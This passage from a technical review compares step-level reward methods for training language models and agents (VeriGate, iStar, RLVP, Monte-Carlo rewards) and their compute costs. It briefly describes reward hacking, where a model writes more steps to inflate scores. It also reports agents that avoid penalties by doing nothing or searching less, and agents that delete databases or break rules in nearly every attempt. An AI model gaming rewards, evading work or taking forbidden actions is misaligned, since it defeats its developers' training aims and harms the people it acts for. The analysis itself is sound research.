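$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta (1-p) = -\nabla_\theta\, p$$

A constant bonus for wrong solutions therefore pushes the model, on average, towards being wrong. Centering removes that push, which is a better reason to use it than noise reduction.

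VeriGate, from Agrawal and colleagues, is stricter and uses step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong. If the group has both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, every answer was wrong for 45.6% of prompts in one mathematics dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. For these prompts, VeriGate gives each step reward-to-go credit and normalizes the sums across the group. It is the only one of the three methods that credits steps separately.

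The next table averages the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Correct answers, a modified GRPO (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| One combined step score per response, always used | 10.0% |
| One combined step score per response, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for steps, always used | 21.7% |
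| Separate credit for steps, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

VeriGate's reported gain of about 20% is an average of relative gains, and its absolute gain over GRPO is 3.0 points. Most of that gain came from restricting when the step scores apply. Crediting steps separately added another 1.1 points. Switching to Dr. GRPO, without step scores, gained 1.8 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate's gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

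Agrawal and colleagues also prove that shifting all of a prompt's summed scores by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. But if a model learns a style that raises the score of every step, the sums rise more for steps that have more steps after them. Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions, one with two steps and one with four, and every step scores 0.8. The first step of the longer solution gets an advantage of 1.72 and the first step of the shorter one gets −0.16, so the model can still gain by writing more steps when every solution in the group is wrong.

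### Rewarding an agent's actions

An agent's work divides into actions, and a bad early action can spoil everything after it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, developed a method called iStar that scores actions without human labels or extra attempts. It trains a second model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones. The reward for an action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$ is

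$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the current update. An action earns a positive reward if it is more likely under the model that has learned from successes. iStar normalizes these rewards across the group, normalizes the final outcomes separately, and adds the two advantages.

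The researchers tested iStar in a simulated online shop and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. They compared it with RLOO, an algorithm that judges each attempt against the average of the others in its group. Over three runs, it raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% in the shop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on Sokoban. In simulated conversations, goal scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, not 14% and 48% as the paper states.

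Several details of the design mattered in the shop, though the researchers tested each with only one run:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6% |
| Step rewards added to the outcome before normalizing | 81.3% |
| A reward for every token instead of every action | 82.0% |
| iStar, step advantages weighted by 0.5 | 79.7% |
| iStar, step advantages weighted by 1 | 89.1% |
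| iStar, step advantages weighted by 2 | 78.1% |

Halving or doubling the weight on the step-level reward removed most of its benefit. Normalizing the rewards before adding them helped, as it did for GDPO with conflicting rewards. Scoring whole actions worked better than scoring individual tokens, because token-level scoring made the training curve fluctuate sharply.

The researchers describe iStar as more stable, and in longer runs its success rate held up while those of two rival methods became erratic. The final results don't show this advantage, since the standard deviation across runs on the shopping task was 2.8 points for iStar and 1.1 for RLOO. However, both figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later decline.

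Li and Shi (2026) observe in *RLVP* that in real tasks a program can often detect a bad action, such as deleting a database or phoning a customer outside business hours, but can seldom determine whether an agent is making progress. Their method therefore keeps the outcome reward and adds a separately normalized penalty to the tokens of each forbidden action.

In five runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66. The agent succeeded 9.7% of the time with the penalty and 12.2% without it, but these rates varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so the experiment can't rule out a real drop in success. The agent also took about three times as many useful actions as before, so it didn't avoid harm by doing nothing.

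On simpler office-style tasks, Li and Shi found that when they used a penalty without an outcome reward, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The search agent that avoided unsafe queries by searching less was a milder case of the same problem. To make the agent follow rules reliably, Li and Shi also had to reward the permitted alternative and show the agent a few examples of it.

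They then used the same method to reward progress. Their explanation of when this works begins with how much the rewards vary within a group. If $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ is the progress score and $\beta$ is its weight, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, only the second term remains, so progress scores help only if some failures get further than others. For software repairs, the natural progress score is the share of tests that pass. But two-thirds of the 48 repairs had only one failing test, and on the rest, all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero. When objectives conflict, the last term is negative, so the two scores can cancel when added.

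Theorem proving was more suitable because the proof checker Lean reports how many goals remain after each step. Li and Shi stopped any run whose entropy collapsed or whose gradients exploded. The table compares runs that used the same optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

| Model | Reward | Iterations to 90% success | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
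| 4 billion | Outcome and progress | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome and progress | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that step rewards can stabilize training, but it is still thin. If the progress reward made no difference, all four breakdowns would occur in the same group of runs about 9% of the time. A more cautious optimizer also prevented breakdowns in the 30-billion-parameter model without any step rewards, though it needed 19.2 iterations. In an earlier single run, the progress reward seemed to make training 2.4 times as fast, but it came out slower when the researchers repeated the identical setup.

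### Counting the cost

Comparisons like these usually give each method the same number of updates, which favours methods that use more computing per update. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, gave each method the same amount of computing instead. They ran 1,668 training runs on six models, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They tested step rewards on four Qwen models, and used the two Llama models only to test ways of choosing prompts.

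The main step reward was a Monte-Carlo reward, which credits each segment with the change in the success rate of sampled continuations, as VinePPO does. The program cut each solution at five points and had the model write four continuations from each cut. These continuations, which the program scored and then threw away, made up 91% of the text the model generated.

The main results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. In the last row, the number of updates for outcome-only training is an estimate based on its average speed.

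| What the two methods had in common | Updates, Monte-Carlo reward | Updates, outcome only | Accuracy difference for Monte-Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 50 | 50 | +1.5 points |
| Generated tokens | 50 | 584 | −14.3 points |
| Training time | 50 | About 190 | −7.8 points |

Each update with the Monte-Carlo reward improved the model slightly more than an outcome-only update, but it used nearly twelve times as many tokens. With equal tokens, outcome-only training could make more updates, and it scored higher in every run. It also scored higher in every run with equal training time, but the gap was smaller. Monte-Carlo updates took only about four times as long, because the continuations can be generated in large batches and are never trained on. On the three other Qwen models, outcome-only training also scored 8 to 10 points higher with equal tokens.

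Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points for equal tokens and 2.2 points for equal time. In another comparison, which allowed longer solutions, the researchers trained with each of four kinds of step reward for as long as outcome-only training took to use its full token budget. The original step reward finished 3.3 points behind outcome-only training. The version with one continuation and an adaptation of VinePPO each finished 1.1 points behind, and a version that also trained on the continuations finished 5.2 points behind.

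A small predictor that estimated the chance of success without generating any continuations did better. With it as a baseline, accuracy was 0.7 points higher than with outcome-only training on the same number of tokens. But fitting the predictor lengthened training by almost a quarter, and accuracy was 0.7 points lower when both methods trained for the same time.

Quickly predicting which prompts the model would solve about half the time, and training on those, did raise accuracy on two of the models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points for the same number of tokens. Most of this gain came from faster learning early in training. Doubling the initial learning rate, with a gradual decrease on one of the models, brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of the accuracy reached with prompt selection.

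### The right direction and a worse model

Singh and colleagues varied the weight on the Monte-Carlo reward in a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates. Accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only training at weights of 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower at a weight of 5.

To check whether wrong step scores caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers took the part of each update that ordinary GRPO can't produce by making whole responses more or less likely. They compared its direction with an independent estimate of the direction that most improves accuracy. Throughout the heavily weighted training, the cosine between the two stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 (1 means the directions are the same), while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

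So this part of the update stayed in a good direction while the model got worse. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large as with low weights. Singh and colleagues say this is consistent with optimizing the step reward too strongly, but they don't claim to have proved it. It would fit the bound that Lu and Jiang used to explain falling objectives, in which an update in a good direction can do harm if it is too large.

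Because entropy rose, a developer watching only for a fall in entropy would have seen nothing wrong. Monitoring response length would not have helped either, because length changed by less than 1% compared with the low-weight runs.

### Where step scores are likely to pay off

The model's success rate is a good first guide to whether step-level rewards will help. With eight attempts per prompt, all eight fail 92% of the time if the success rate is 1%, and 66% of the time if it is 5%. At a success rate of 50%, all eight fail on fewer than one prompt in 200, so the final answers already provide a signal for almost every prompt. The Monte-Carlo reward helps little when the success rate is very low, because nearly all of its continuations will fail too. Rewarding partial progress that a program can check, such as the goals remaining in a proof, is much more useful in that case.

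A developer can test whether step-level rewards are likely to help before training by sampling a few dozen groups of responses from the starting model. If every failed attempt gets the same step score, the scores will add nothing. Groups with both right and wrong answers show whether the scorer gives the right ones higher scores. If it often doesn't, it can still be used to rank failures, but adding its scores to the outcome reward in every group would be risky. The test needs to be repeated during training because the scorer may be less accurate on the responses the model learns to write.

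The compute that step-level rewards need depends on where the scores come from. Kim and Kumar ran a moderation program on reasoning and answers that the model had already written, so their segment-level rewards needed no continuations. If such scoring adds 5% to the compute for each update, a budget that covered 584 updates would still cover 556. The deficits of 14.3 and 7.8 points therefore don't apply directly to segment scores that need little compute. Other scores need an intermediate amount. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter scorer to train a model a fifth of its size, and their efficiency figures don't fully count the scorer's compute. In the theorem-proving experiments, the graphics processors sat nearly idle while Lean checked each step.

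More outcome-only updates can replace the Monte-Carlo reward, which only estimates the chance of a correct answer, but they can't replace a step score that measures something the outcome leaves out, such as a penalty for deleting a database. Li and Shi's agents learned their office-style tasks from outcome rewards and still broke the rules in nearly every attempt.
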